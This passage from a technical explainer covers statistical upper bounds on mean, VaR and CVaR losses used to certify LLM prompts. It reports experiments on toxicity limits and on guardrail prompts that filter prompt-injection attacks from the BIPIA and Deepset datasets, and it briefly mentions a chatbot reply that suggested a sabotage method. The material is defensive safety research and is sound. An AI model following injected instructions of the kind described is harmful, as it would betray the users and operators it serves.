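(0.056 × 0.2 + 0.086 × 0.6 + 0.058 × 1) / 0.2 ≈ 0.605.

The exact Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin, 0.121, would lower the first figure only to 0.78. The cruder method of adding λ to the sample CVaR gives 0.91.

The last term, which uses the maximum possible loss x_max = 1, contributes 0.61 of the 0.79, although no loss in the sample was above 0.6. If the loss could reach 10 instead of 1, the same sample would give a bound of about 6.3. A company that wants to control CVaR should therefore use a loss defined to have a low maximum. The bound on VaR depends on x_max only when no height reaches β.

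More data reduces the last term. For this sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound on CVaR is 0.30 + 4ε. With 1,000 queries in the same proportions, it would be about 0.45, and the Berk–Jones bound would be about 0.36. Lowering the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound to 0.40 would take about 2,400 queries.

### One curve, several risk measures

The company can read other measures off the same heights.

| Risk measure | Sample value | Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound | Berk–Jones bound |
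|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.076 | 0.196 | 0.161 |
| VaR at 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| VaR at 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| VaR-interval, 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| CVaR at 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.605 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.83 |

All six bounds in a column hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%, even if the company picks the measures after seeing the losses. It must still choose between the two columns in advance.

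Both methods bound VaR at level 0.8 by ten times its sample value. The bounds are this high because exactly 80 of the 100 losses are 0.02, so the sample quantile function jumps at 0.8. At level 0.65, both bounds would be 0.02.

A company can also turn any of these bounds into a hypothesis test, as Farzaneh and Simeone explain. The hypothesis is that the risk exceeds α, and the p-value is the smallest δ at which the upper bound falls to α. For a limit of 0.7 on CVaR at 0.8, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin would have to be 0.1, which corresponds to δ = exp(−2). The p-value is therefore about 0.135, so the company cannot approve this prompt at δ = 0.05. The p-value shows how far the prompt was from passing, but it doesn't justify raising δ afterwards.

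### When a binomial test is enough

A limit on a single VaR does not require the quantile bound. VaR at β is at most α when at least a share β of losses are at most α. The company can therefore count the validation replies with losses above α and test whether the share of such replies in the population could exceed 1 − β.

In the example, the company might want VaR at 0.9 to be at most 0.2. Five of the 100 losses exceed 0.2. If 10% of all queries produced losses above 0.2, a sample of 100 would contain five or fewer such losses with probability 5.8%. That is slightly above δ = 0.05, so the prompt fails. With four such losses, the probability would be 2.4% and the prompt would pass.

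The company can get the same answer from an upper bound on the share of unacceptable replies. The standard one is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the share at which a count no higher than the observed one has probability δ. Here it is 10.2%, just above the permitted 10%. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* recommends this bound for pass/fail losses. Its coverage is at least 1 − δ, and usually somewhat higher because a count can take only whole values, though the paper describes it as exactly 1 − δ.

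The binomial test and the single-order-statistic bound are equivalent, because the k-th smallest loss is at most α exactly when at least k losses are at most α. In the example, the single-order-statistic bound on VaR at 0.9 is the 96th smallest loss, which is 0.6, so neither method can guarantee that VaR is at most 0.2.

The objection is correct for a company that needs to bound only one VaR, at a level fixed in advance. Zollo and colleagues' chatbot company is an example, since it requires VaR at 0.925 to be no more than 0.05. If it tested one prompt on 500 queries at δ = 0.05, the methods would allow the following numbers of replies with a loss above 0.05.

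| Method | Replies above 0.05 allowed |
|---|---|
| Binomial test | 27 |
| Berk–Jones | 20 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 10 |

A prompt with 24 such replies would pass only the binomial test. Snell and colleagues report that the single order statistic gives the tightest bound on a single VaR.

The binomial test counts the losses above α but doesn't measure how far above it they are, so it cannot bound CVaR. It also covers only one level. In the 100-loss example, the 96th smallest loss bounds quantiles up to a level of about 0.91. If an auditor later asks about the 95th percentile, that bound gives only the largest possible loss. Running a second test at the full δ would raise the chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong.

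### The MS-COCO experiment

Snell and colleagues used the MS-COCO photographs to compare the methods on all these measures. A neural network gives each photograph a score for each of 80 kinds of object, and the system lists every kind whose score reaches a threshold. The candidates were 500 equally spaced thresholds, which correspond to the candidate prompts for a language model.

The loss is 1 minus the average of two shares: the share of the kinds of object present that the system lists, and the share of absent kinds that it leaves out. Suppose a photograph shows two of 80 possible kinds of object, and the system lists one of them along with three that are absent. The shares are 1/2 and 75/78, and the loss is about 0.27.

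In each of 1,000 trials, they randomly divided 2,000 photographs into 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. They calculated a bound for every threshold at δ = 0.05/500 = 0.0001. They chose the threshold with the lowest bound, called that bound the guarantee, and measured the threshold's actual risk on the test photographs. They used β = 0.9 for VaR and CVaR, and an interval from 0.85 to 0.95 for the VaR-interval. The table gives the average guarantees.

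| Method | VaR | VaR-interval | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single order statistics | 0.166 | 0.189 | 0.454 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.287 | 0.581 | 0.971 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.453 |
| Berk–Jones, one-sided truncation | not reported | 0.183 | 0.419 |
| Berk–Jones, two-sided truncation | not reported | 0.182 | not applicable |
| Actual risk of the chosen thresholds | 0.132 to 0.150 | 0.137 to 0.144 | 0.207 to 0.228 |

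Using Berk–Jones to cover every quantile level, instead of covering only the 90th percentile, raised the guaranteed bound on VaR only modestly, from 0.166 to 0.179, and produced a curve that can also be used for other measures. The thresholds chosen by the two methods had almost the same actual VaR, 0.132 and 0.134.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov guarantee on CVaR is 0.971, close to the largest possible loss of 1, because the mixture formula gives that loss most of the weight. At δ = 0.0001, the margin ε is about 0.096. CVaR at 0.9 averages the top 0.1 of the quantile levels, and the margin covers nearly all of that range, so λ is 0.96. The other 4% of the weight goes to the sample CVaR at level 0.996, which is the average of the two largest of the 500 losses. If that average is about 0.3, the bound is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.3 ≈ 0.97. The losses at the other 498 photographs have practically no influence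 on it. Correcting for 500 thresholds increases the weight on the largest possible loss, but even for a single threshold at δ = 0.05 that weight would be 55%.

The same margin also weakens the guarantee on the VaR-interval. The highest Kolmogorov–Smirnov height is 0.904, so the 46% of the interval from 0.85 to 0.95 that lies above it is assigned a loss of 1. This contributes 0.46 to the guarantee of 0.581.

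For CVaR and the VaR-interval, the grids of single order statistics gave nearly the same guarantees as the full Berk–Jones bound. The advantage of the Berk–Jones bound here is that it covers every quantile level, so the user does not have to choose a grid.

Truncation lowered the CVaR guarantee from 0.453 to 0.419. The actual CVaR of the chosen thresholds hardly changed, from 0.208 to 0.207, so the tighter bound did not lead to better thresholds. It helps with approval instead, since on average a company with a limit of 0.43 could approve a threshold with the truncated bound but not with the full one. For the VaR-interval, truncation lowered the guarantee by only 0.007.

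Even the truncated guarantee is twice the actual CVaR. Part of this gap is unavoidable for any curve built in this way from 500 losses at δ = 0.0001. The curve's height at the largest loss cannot exceed 0.982, the solution of u⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0001. The curve therefore assigns a loss of 1 to at least 1.8% of levels, which adds 0.18 to a CVaR that averages over only 10% of levels. With 2,000 photographs, this contribution could be as low as 0.05. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method and reports considerably less conservative results on the same kind of data.

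Snell and colleagues also tried a weaker combination, applying the closed-form Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin separately at each of the 50 grid levels for CVaR. Dividing δ by a further 50 raises the margin to 0.115, which is more than the width of the range from 0.9 to 1. Every threshold then gets a bound of exactly 1, so the bounds are valid but give no basis for choosing between thresholds. The chosen threshold had an actual CVaR of 0.500, more than twice that of the other methods' choices. The system gets the same loss of 0.5 by listing all 80 kinds of object or none.

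### Bounds on the mean, and conversions between measures

The same experiment shows how the curves compare with methods designed for the mean. The chosen thresholds had an actual mean loss of 0.048.

| Method | Guarantee on the mean |
|---|---|
| Waudby-Smith–Ramdas, for the mean only | 0.055 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.088 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus, for the mean only | 0.097 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.142 |

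The Kolmogorov–Smirnov figure is close to the actual mean plus the margin of 0.096. Berk–Jones does better than one specialised method but much worse than the other, which adapts to how much the losses vary. A company interested only in the mean should use a bound made for the mean.

Some guarantees convert into others, but the conversions are loose. By Markov's inequality, a loss with mean μ exceeds x on at most a share μ/x of queries. Setting that share to 1 − β shows that VaR at β is at most μ/(1 − β). The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound on the mean is 0.097, so at β = 0.9 the bound on VaR is 0.097/0.1 = 0.97 (Snell and colleagues report 0.968), compared with 0.166 from the single order statistic. A bound on CVaR is also a bound on VaR at the same level, but the best such bound here is 0.419.

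### Choosing by one measure and reporting another

When a company chooses a threshold or a prompt by its bound on one measure, the bounds on the other measures remain valid for that choice, but they may be higher than necessary. Snell and colleagues measured the difference with Berk–Jones on three datasets. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs from 100 classes, which the model CLIP classified without training on them. Go Emotions consists of Reddit comments labelled with up to 28 emotions. The table gives the average VaR and CVaR guarantees for thresholds chosen in two ways.

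| Dataset | VaR, chosen by mean | VaR, chosen by VaR | CVaR, chosen by mean | CVaR, chosen by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 0.203 | 0.179 | 0.472 | 0.453 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.507 | 0.411 | 0.664 | 0.627 |
| Go Emotions | 0.503 | 0.230 | 0.700 | 0.570 |

The choice of measure matters most on Go Emotions, where the VaR bound is more than twice as high for a threshold selected by its mean as for one selected by VaR. On MS-COCO the differences are small. On CIFAR-100, choosing by CVaR instead of the mean lowered the CVaR bound by only 0.037 but raised the bound on the mean from 0.156 to 0.353. A company that has not settled on a measure can calculate all of the bounds for every candidate and compare them before deciding.

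In further tests, Snell and colleagues fixed a single threshold beforehand, so the guarantees differed only because of the bounds. The truncated Berk–Jones bounds were lowest for the VaR-interval on all three datasets. They were also lowest for CVaR on MS-COCO and on nursery-school applications, where the researchers bounded CVaR separately for families in better and worse financial circumstances.

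### How often the bounds failed

If F ≥ G everywhere, every risk bound holds, so a risk bound can fail only on a validation set for which the CDF bound also fails. A risk bound can still hold when the CDF bound fails, and in practice it usually did. In the earlier fixed-predictor trials on CIFAR-100 and Go Emotions, the CDF bounds had failure rates between 2.0% and 4.3%. The bounds on the VaR-interval from 0.6 to 0.9, calculated from those CDF bounds, failed far less often.

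| Method | CIFAR-100 | Go Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0% | 0% |
| Berk–Jones | 0% | 0% |
| One-sided truncation | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two-sided truncation | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The bound on a VaR-interval or CVaR can still hold when G rises above F at some loss, even though a single such crossing counts as a failure of the curve. Both measures average over many levels, so if G is slightly too high near one loss and well below F elsewhere, the average is still an upper bound. The crossing may also lie outside the range that the measure uses. For example, an error in G at the median doesn't affect a bound on CVaR at 0.9.

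For CVaR, the term at the largest possible loss adds further protection. In the 100-loss example, the Berk–Jones bound on CVaR at 0.8 was 0.605. If no query in the population produces a loss above 0.6, the true CVaR cannot exceed 0.6, so the bound is correct no matter how wrong the heights at 0.02 and 0.2 are.

These low failure rates mean that the bounds are more cautious than the user requested. In these experiments, a company that sets δ = 0.05 and looks only at the VaR-interval gets something closer to 99.5% confidence than 95%, and its bound is higher as a result. Truncation removes some of this excess caution, which is consistent with its higher failure rates in the table.

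On MS-COCO, where the bounds had to cover 500 thresholds, failures were even rarer. For the chosen threshold, the curve failed in at most 0.7% of trials, and the bounds on CVaR and the VaR-interval failed in at most 0.1%. Snell and colleagues attribute this to dividing δ by 500 when neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same losses. The division is valid whether or not the candidates are independent, although Snell and colleagues describe it as assuming independence. It is more conservative than necessary when the same unlucky validation set makes the bounds for many candidates fail together.

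## Choosing among many prompts with one validation set

A bound calculated at level δ is wrong with probability at most δ for one prompt. A company with 25 prompts calculates 25 bounds from the same validation queries and deploys a prompt whose bound looks good, so it needs a guarantee that covers the whole list. Zollo and colleagues state this guarantee for a set of prompts. A set P̂ is a risk-controlling prompt set if

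P(R(p) ≤ α for every prompt p in P̂) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R(p) is the true risk of prompt p. An empty set meets the definition automatically, so a procedure may approve nothing.

### The algorithm and its proof

Before running any queries, the company fixes its list of m prompts, the loss, the risk measure, α, δ and the type of bound. It then takes these steps:

1. Run every prompt on all n validation queries and score the responses.
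2. Calculate one list of heights at level δ/m, and place these heights at each prompt's sorted losses to get its CDF lower bound.
3. Turn each curve into an upper bound R̂(p) on the chosen risk measure.
4. Keep the prompts for which R̂(p) is at most α.

Dividing δ by m is the Bonferroni correction. Snell and colleagues use a union bound to prove that it works. Each curve rises above its prompt's true loss CDF with probability at most δ/m. The probability that at least one of the m curves does so is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most m × δ/m = δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no curve rises above its true CDF, every true risk R(p) is at most R̂(p), and every prompt the company kept has a risk of at most α.

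The proof holds even though all the prompts answer the same queries.

Since the guarantee covers all the kept prompts together, the company can deploy any of them, however it chooses among them. It could take the prompt with the lowest risk bound. Zollo and colleagues suggest a second stage, used in their chatbot experiment, that picks the kept prompt with the highest average helpfulness on the same validation queries. Reusing the queries doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it makes the chosen prompt's helpfulness score too high on average, because a prompt can win partly by luck. A company that wants to publish that score should measure it on new queries.

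### What happens without the correction

A company that deploys only one prompt may still need more than one valid bound if it chooses that prompt from many. Suppose it requires, as before, that at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. All 25 of its prompts narrowly break this rule, with higher scores on 7.6% of queries. At δ = 0.05, the binomial test for a single prompt allows up to 27 replies above 0.05 among 500. Each prompt has a 3.3% chance of producing 27 or fewer and therefore passing.

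If the prompts fail on unrelated queries, the chance that at least one of the 25 passes is about 57%. Every approval here is a mistake, so the company would deploy an unsafe prompt more than half the time while believing its error rate was 5%. At the corrected level of 0.05/25 = 0.002, the test allows only 21 such replies, and the chance of a wrong approval falls to 3.4%.

The problem also arises when prompts break the rule by a wider margin. If all 25 had high scores on 8% of queries, the uncorrected test would still approve at least one of them 33% of the time. More generally, Farzaneh and Simeone calculate that 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false approval, produce at least one false approval 39.5% of the time.

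### The price of a longer list

For the closed-form Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, replacing δ by δ/m gives a margin of

ε = √( ln(m/δ) / (2n) ).

The margin grows slowly with the number of prompts, because that number appears only inside a logarithm. The table uses n = 500 and δ = 0.05. Its middle columns show how many replies above the toxicity limit each method allows under the 92.5% rule.

| Prompts | Margin ε | Binomial test allows | Kolmogorov–Smirnov allows | Queries needed for a margin of 0.055 |
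|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 27 | 10 | 500 |
| 20 | 0.077 | 21 | No prompt can pass | 1,000 |
| 500 | 0.096 | 17 | No prompt can pass | About 1,540 |

The margin grows by 41% from one prompt to 20, and by another 24% from 20 to 500. With a million prompts, it would be 0.130.

A slightly larger margin can still matter a lot in the tail. With 20 prompts, the highest Kolmogorov–Smirnov height is 0.923, which is below 0.925, so the company would reject every prompt, including one that never produced a toxic reply. Berk–Jones avoids this problem here because its height at the largest loss would be 0.976, even with the cautious union bound.

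Adding a promising prompt to the list is therefore usually worth the cost, but adding hundreds of near-duplicates is not.

### Similar prompts, and other ways to correct

The bounds for similarly worded prompts tend to fail together, which makes the correction stricter than necessary. The same was true for the 500 neighbouring thresholds that Snell and colleagues tested. If all 25 prompts were identical, the chance of any bound failing would be 0.2%, but the company allowed 5%.

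Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the prompts. Before looking at the validation losses, the company uses separate data or its own judgement to rank its prompts from most to least promising. It then tests them in that order, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure.

In Farzaneh and Simeone's proof, the company can approve an unsafe prompt only if it approves the first unsafe prompt in the ranking, because otherwise it stops there or earlier. It approves that first one with probability at most δ, so the probability that it approves any unsafe prompt is also at most δ.

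Under the 92.5% rule, each prompt could then have 27 toxic replies instead of 21. But if the ranking puts a prompt with 30 toxic replies first, the company approves nothing, even if the next prompt has only five.

Farzaneh and Simeone also cover several corrections that need no ranking. Holm's method compares the smallest of the prompts' p-values with δ/25, the next with δ/24, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. It approves every prompt that Bonferroni approves and sometimes more, though it adds little when few prompts pass. It is valid however the prompts' losses depend on each other. Šidák's correction assumes independence and barely raises the per-prompt level for 25 prompts, from Bonferroni's 0.00200 to 0.00205.

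Only the Westfall–Young method directly uses similarity. It resamples the data to estimate how often the tests fail together, then sets a less strict cut-off. However, resampling generally makes the guarantee approximate for small samples.

Despite these gains, fixed-sequence testing and Holm's method establish only that the approved prompts meet the limit the company tested. The Bonferroni correction makes all the curves correct simultaneously, so the company can also report each prompt's bound or switch from VaR to CVaR after seeing the losses. A company that has settled on one measure and one limit loses little by using Holm's method.

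A company should be more careful with methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of unsafe prompts among those approved. These methods approve more prompts, but the company deploys only one. If toxic prompts also tend to be the most helpful, picking the most helpful approved prompt could select an unsafe one much more often than the false discovery rate suggests.

### Prompts written with the validation data

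All these corrections require the list of prompts to be complete before anyone uses the validation data. In practice, people often read the worst replies, add a sentence to prevent them and run the same queries again. The losses fall, but part of the improvement may apply only to those queries. A prompt could even contain all 500 validation queries with ideal answers. Its validation losses would then be close to zero even if its losses on new queries were high.

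Correcting for the number of prompts that the company tried isn't enough if someone wrote any of them in response to the validation data. The union bound needs each prompt to be fixed in advance, so that its losses are independent draws from its own loss distribution. A prompt written in response to the data is one of many that someone might have written, and the correction would have to cover all of them.

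That is possible in principle. A prompt of 50 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 50,000⁵⁰ possible texts, a finite list that doesn't depend on the data. But with 500 queries, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin would be 0.74, and reducing it to 0.055 would take about 91,000 queries.

The simple remedy is to test the final prompt on fresh data. The company optimises the prompt on one set of queries, stops changing it, and tests it once on another set at the full δ. If the company splits 500 queries in half, the margin for the final prompt is 0.077, the same as for testing 20 fixed prompts on all 500.

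Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, used this approach for short programs that pack virtual machines, schedule requests or route network traffic. The loss was the new program's cost minus an existing program's cost on the same workload. A language model wrote the programs and revised them using the CVaR of this loss at 0.95 as feedback. After the search, the researchers fixed the final program and used about 28,000 new workloads to compute a Kolmogorov–Smirnov upper bound on its CVaR, with δ = 0.01. They certified the program if the bound was below zero.

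They certified 24 of 35 programs and called the other 11 results inconclusive. On one of the seven tasks, the five programs improved the average cost, but none was certified. The test set had to be large because CVaR at 0.95 depends only on the worst 5% of losses. Even with 28,000 workloads, the margin is about 0.009, so the bound puts about 18% of its weight on the largest possible loss. Each guarantee also applies only to its own program, so the chance that at least one of the 35 bounds is wrong could be as high as 35%.

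Data is fresh for only one test. If the final prompt fails and the company revises it in response, the second set of queries has become part of the search.

### Limiting what the search learns

Another way to reuse a validation set is to limit the information the search receives from it. Suppose a program writes 20 prompts in sequence and, after each one, receives only a pass or fail result. If everything else about the program is fixed, including its random choices, the first prompt is known in advance. The second can be one of two, depending on whether the first passed, and the third can be one of four. In total, the program could test any of 2²⁰ − 1 prompts, or about a million.

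This list is fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, and the data determine only which path the program takes through it. The union bound therefore applies to the million possible prompts, with the margin of 0.130 calculated above, compared with 0.077 for 20 prompts fixed in advance. If the program also received the exact losses or the worst replies, the number of possible paths would be enormous.

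In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) developed a more efficient version of this idea. A guardrail is a filter that decides whether to block a text, such as a user's message or a model's reply. Here, the filter is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that tells it what to block. Its risk R is the share of attacks it lets through, and its utility U is the share of harmless texts it allows. The loss on each attack is pass/fail, so the researchers bound the mean loss with the Clopper–Pearson method instead of using quantile bounds.

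Their definition of a valid selection adds a condition on utility to Zollo and colleagues' definition. A procedure returns a set of approved prompts and one prompt p̂ from that set to deploy. It is (α, ε, δ)-valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

- every approved prompt has R(p) ≤ α, and
- U(p̂) is within ε of the highest utility in the approved set.

In this definition, ε is a tolerance on utility and is unrelated to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin. The comparison covers only approved prompts, so the search may have missed a better prompt.

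### Two procedures for guardrail prompts

Jawad and colleagues divided each dataset into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for testing. Their simpler procedure, CPS, uses the existing prompt optimiser GEPA to write 20 prompts from random samples of the training data. These prompts are fixed before the certification data are used, so the usual union bound applies. CPS bounds each prompt's risk on the certification attacks at level δ/20, keeps the prompts whose bound is at most α, and deploys the one that allows the largest number of harmless certification texts.

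The utility tolerance comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If every utility estimate is within t of the true value, the approved prompt with the highest estimate has a utility at most 2t below that of the best approved prompt. For the largest dataset, with 897 harmless certification texts and a further 10% failure probability for utility, this tolerance is 0.12.

The second procedure, CRISP, writes prompts in response to earlier results. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrites up to two prompts. One rewrite starts from an approved prompt and tries to allow more harmless texts. The other starts from a prompt without approval and tries to catch more attacks. The model sees a few examples of mistakes, all from the training data. CRISP tests each new prompt with a method called Guess-and-Check, which Ryan Rogers and colleagues published in 2020:

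- **Guess.** Calculate an upper bound on the risk from the training attacks. If it exceeds α, reject the prompt without using the certification data.
- **Check.** Otherwise, calculate a bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is higher, report the training bound. The search then learns only that the check succeeded.
- **Round.** If the check fails, report a rounded version of the certification result plus a safety margin. If no valid rounding is available, stop the search.

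The training bound is not trustworthy alone, because the prompts were written to do well on the training data. The check supplies the guarantee.

The proof uses the same tree of possible prompts as the yes/no example. A successful check adds only one branch, because the search already has the training bound. A failed check adds a branch for every rounded value that CRISP might report. Guess-and-Check gives each possible prompt its own share of δ, with smaller shares for prompts that come later in the search or follow failed checks. The shares add up to no more than δ, so the union bound covers every path. CRISP doesn't use the harmless certification texts until the end, so it can use them to choose among the approved prompts.

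The shares shrink quickly. With δ = 0.1, the first check has a level of 0.037. After 20 successful checks, the next has a level of about 0.00008, whereas a Bonferroni correction for all 41 prompts that CRISP can test would give each 0.0024. Such small levels can end the search early on a small dataset. For example, the Deepset dataset has 58 training attacks, and CRISP can make at most four checks on it at α = 0.1. After that, even a prompt that misses none of the 58 has a training bound above 0.1.

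### What the guardrail experiments found

The main experiments used two datasets of prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. In BIPIA, the attacks are hidden inside ordinary documents, while Deepset contains direct attacks in user messages. The researchers set δ = 0.1 and used two OpenAI models as the filter. The table shows the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of harmless texts allowed, on BIPIA's test data.

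| Limit α | CPS, GPT-4o-mini | CRISP, GPT-4o-mini | CPS, GPT-5.4-mini | CRISP, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.58 | None approved | 0.01 / 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 / 0.86 | 0.11 / 0.86 | None approved | 0.14 / 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 / 0.88 | 0.20 / 0.86 | 0.17 / 0.86 | 0.18 / 0.89 |

Every approved prompt stayed within its limit on the test data, and the same was true on Deepset. The unoptimised prompt missed 60% of BIPIA attacks with GPT-4o-mini and 38% with GPT-5.4-mini.

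CPS approved no prompt in four of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and limit, while CRISP always approved at least one. But with GPT-4o-mini and α = 0.1, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of harmless texts, compared with 16% for the CPS prompt. The extra caution that an adaptive search requires can be a disadvantage when a fixed list already contains a good prompt.

A single test split tests the limit only once, so Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random samples of BIPIA. At α = 0.2, CRISP approved a prompt in 49 samples, and all 49 prompts met the limit on the test data. At α = 0.3, it approved a prompt in all 50, and all met the limit. The average missed-attack rates were 0.09 and 0.15, about half the limits. The samples overlap, so they provide less evidence than 50 separate datasets would, but the procedure looks more cautious than δ = 0.1 requires.

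Most of the benefit came in the early rounds. In one longer run at α = 0.2, the original prompt failed, and the first rewrite passed but allowed only 50% of harmless texts. That figure rose to 83% after ten rounds, and another 30 rounds did not improve it.

The researchers also tested filters for replies that leak confidential instructions or personal data, with α = 0.3. CPS and CRISP met the limit, but so did three existing optimisers that offer no guarantee. The certificate was still useful in those cases because the company would know the limit held before it saw any test results.

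The tree argument should also work for quantile bounds if the only feedback to the search is whether each prompt passed, because the argument requires only a bound that is valid for any prompt fixed in advance. Jawad and colleagues did not try this. Their experiments cover one pass/fail loss and a model whose replies contain no deliberate randomness.

### Several losses at once

A company may want to limit both toxicity and factual errors. Zollo and colleagues count each pair of a prompt and a loss as a separate test. With 25 prompts and two losses, the company calculates 50 curves, each at level δ/50. For 500 queries and δ = 0.05, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin rises from 0.079 with one loss to 0.083 with two. Different risk measures for the same loss need no further correction, because they all come from the same curve. The company can then keep the prompts that meet every limit, or rank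 them by a sum of the bounds.

The company needs the extra division if it wants to report all 50 curves or add bounds together, but not if it only wants to approve prompts that meet both limits. An unsafe prompt breaks the limit on at least one loss, and the company can approve it only if the bound for that loss is wrong. When each curve uses level δ/25, that bound is wrong with probability at most δ/25, no matter how many other limits the prompt must meet.

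### When no prompt passes

An empty set means the data did not show any prompt to be safe enough. It doesn't prove that all prompts are unsafe, and the company should find out which of several causes made the set empty.

Sometimes the losses are too high for the bounds to be useful. Zollo and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, to summarise news articles. The loss was one minus the overlap with a human summary, and it averaged between 0.80 and 0.85. The bounds were too close to 1, especially for the tail. Zollo and colleagues suggest that an organisation in this position may need to improve the model before deploying it. A better loss might also help, since overlap with one human summary is a crude measure of quality.

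In other cases, the validation set is too small. Deepset has 149 certification attacks. With 20 candidate prompts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, CPS approves a prompt only if it misses at most five attacks, or 3.4%. A single prompt fixed in advance could miss nine and still be approved. CPS approved no prompts on Deepset with either model, and a prompt with a true risk of 5% would usually have failed.

BIPIA has 903 certification attacks, so at α = 0.2 a prompt could miss about 16% of them and still pass. Even so, CPS approved no prompts with GPT-5.4-mini. Weak prompts are probably the cause, since the prompt that GEPA produced from the full training set missed 40% of test attacks.

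The heights don't depend on the losses, so before spending anything, a company can calculate how good a prompt's results would have to be to pass. If even a perfect prompt would fail, as with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound for 20 prompts above, the company needs more queries, fewer prompts or a different bound.

If no prompt passes, the company may raise α. With the Bonferroni correction, all the risk bounds hold simultaneously, so it can truthfully report the lowest one and decide whether that risk is acceptable. It cannot raise δ, or collect more queries and test again at the same δ, because a second attempt gives an unsafe prompt another chance to pass. If it expects to need a second round, it can reserve half of δ for that round at the start.

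### Where the computing cost lies

Running the language model takes nearly all the computation, and calculating the bounds takes very little. With 25 prompts and 500 queries, the company needs 12,500 responses and a loss for each. If a second model scores the responses, that takes another 12,500 calls. Zollo and colleagues point out that the method adds the least computation when the company already scores these responses to compare its prompts.

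Lengthening the list from 20 prompts to 500 therefore raises the margin by only 24%, but it requires 25 times as many responses. Fixed-sequence testing can save some of this computation, because the company never has to run the prompts after the first failure.

Searching for prompts takes extra computation. On BIPIA, certifying 20 prompts with CPS takes 36,000 calls to the filter, in addition to 20 runs of the optimiser. CRISP could need up to about 98,000 calls if it tested all 41 prompts on all the training and certification data. Each call produces only one word, so the computation is modest for a guardrail, but it would be much greater for a chatbot that writes full replies. CPS can also reuse its prompts and results for a new limit α, whereas CRISP has to run the search again.

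## What the prompt experiments found and what the guarantee covers

Zollo and colleagues tested their approach on a chatbot, code generation and medical summaries, using language models from 2022 and 2023. They selected a chatbot prompt with a bound on VaR, but none of their experiments bounded CVaR.

### The chatbot experiment

The chatbot ran on Flan-T5-XXL, an open Google model from 2022 with 11.3 billion parameters. Its queries came from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic built for training helpful and harmless assistants. The candidates were 20 system prompts, instructions placed before each user's message. The paper's appendix lists 50. All 50 begin with a statement that the model is a helpful chatbot, followed by a sentence about being friendly, accurate or supportive. None includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

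The model answered 3,500 validation queries with each prompt. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each reply for general toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on someone's identity, and the highest of the six scores was the loss. A reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a separate part of Anthropic's data, rated how helpful each reply was.

As in the earlier example, a prompt passed if the Berk–Jones bound on VaR at 0.925 was at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05 for the whole list. Dividing δ among 20 prompts leaves 0.0025 for each. At that level, a binomial test on 3,500 queries would pass a prompt with scores above 0.05 on up to about 6.3% of its validation replies. Berk–Jones is somewhat stricter, and a crude union bound over all 3,500 order statistics is stricter still, with a limit of about 5.4%. The Berk–Jones cut-off therefore lies between these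 two figures, not far below the 7.5% that the rule permits in the population.

The prompt with the highest average helpfulness did not pass, and its VaR on held-out test queries was above the 0.05 limit. Zollo and colleagues picked the most helpful prompt that passed, and its VaR on the test queries stayed below the limit. The two prompts are hard to tell apart by reading them. One asks the model to give accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the other asks it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind.

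Zollo and colleagues also looked at the reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity for each prompt, meaning that 7.5% of replies scored at least as high. With the most helpful prompt, that reply suggested a method to a user who had asked for help with a deadly act of sabotage. With the prompt that passed, it was a harmless answer to a trivia question. When they gave the model the sabotage request with this second prompt, it refused. These examples are weak evidence because they cover only two queries out of thousands.

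The experiment compares a rule that ignores toxicity with a rule that limits it, so it mostly demonstrates the value of checking the tail. A company could have checked the 92.5th percentile of each prompt's validation scores without calculating a bound, and with 3,500 queries that would probably have ruled out any prompt that clearly broke the limit. The bound matters for prompts close to the limit, where the sample percentile could fall on either side by chance. The results come from a single set of test queries, so they cannot show how often the procedure approves a bad prompt. Snell and colleagues' 1,000 repeated trials on images and Reddit comments are better evidence for that.

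### Code, medical questions and news summaries

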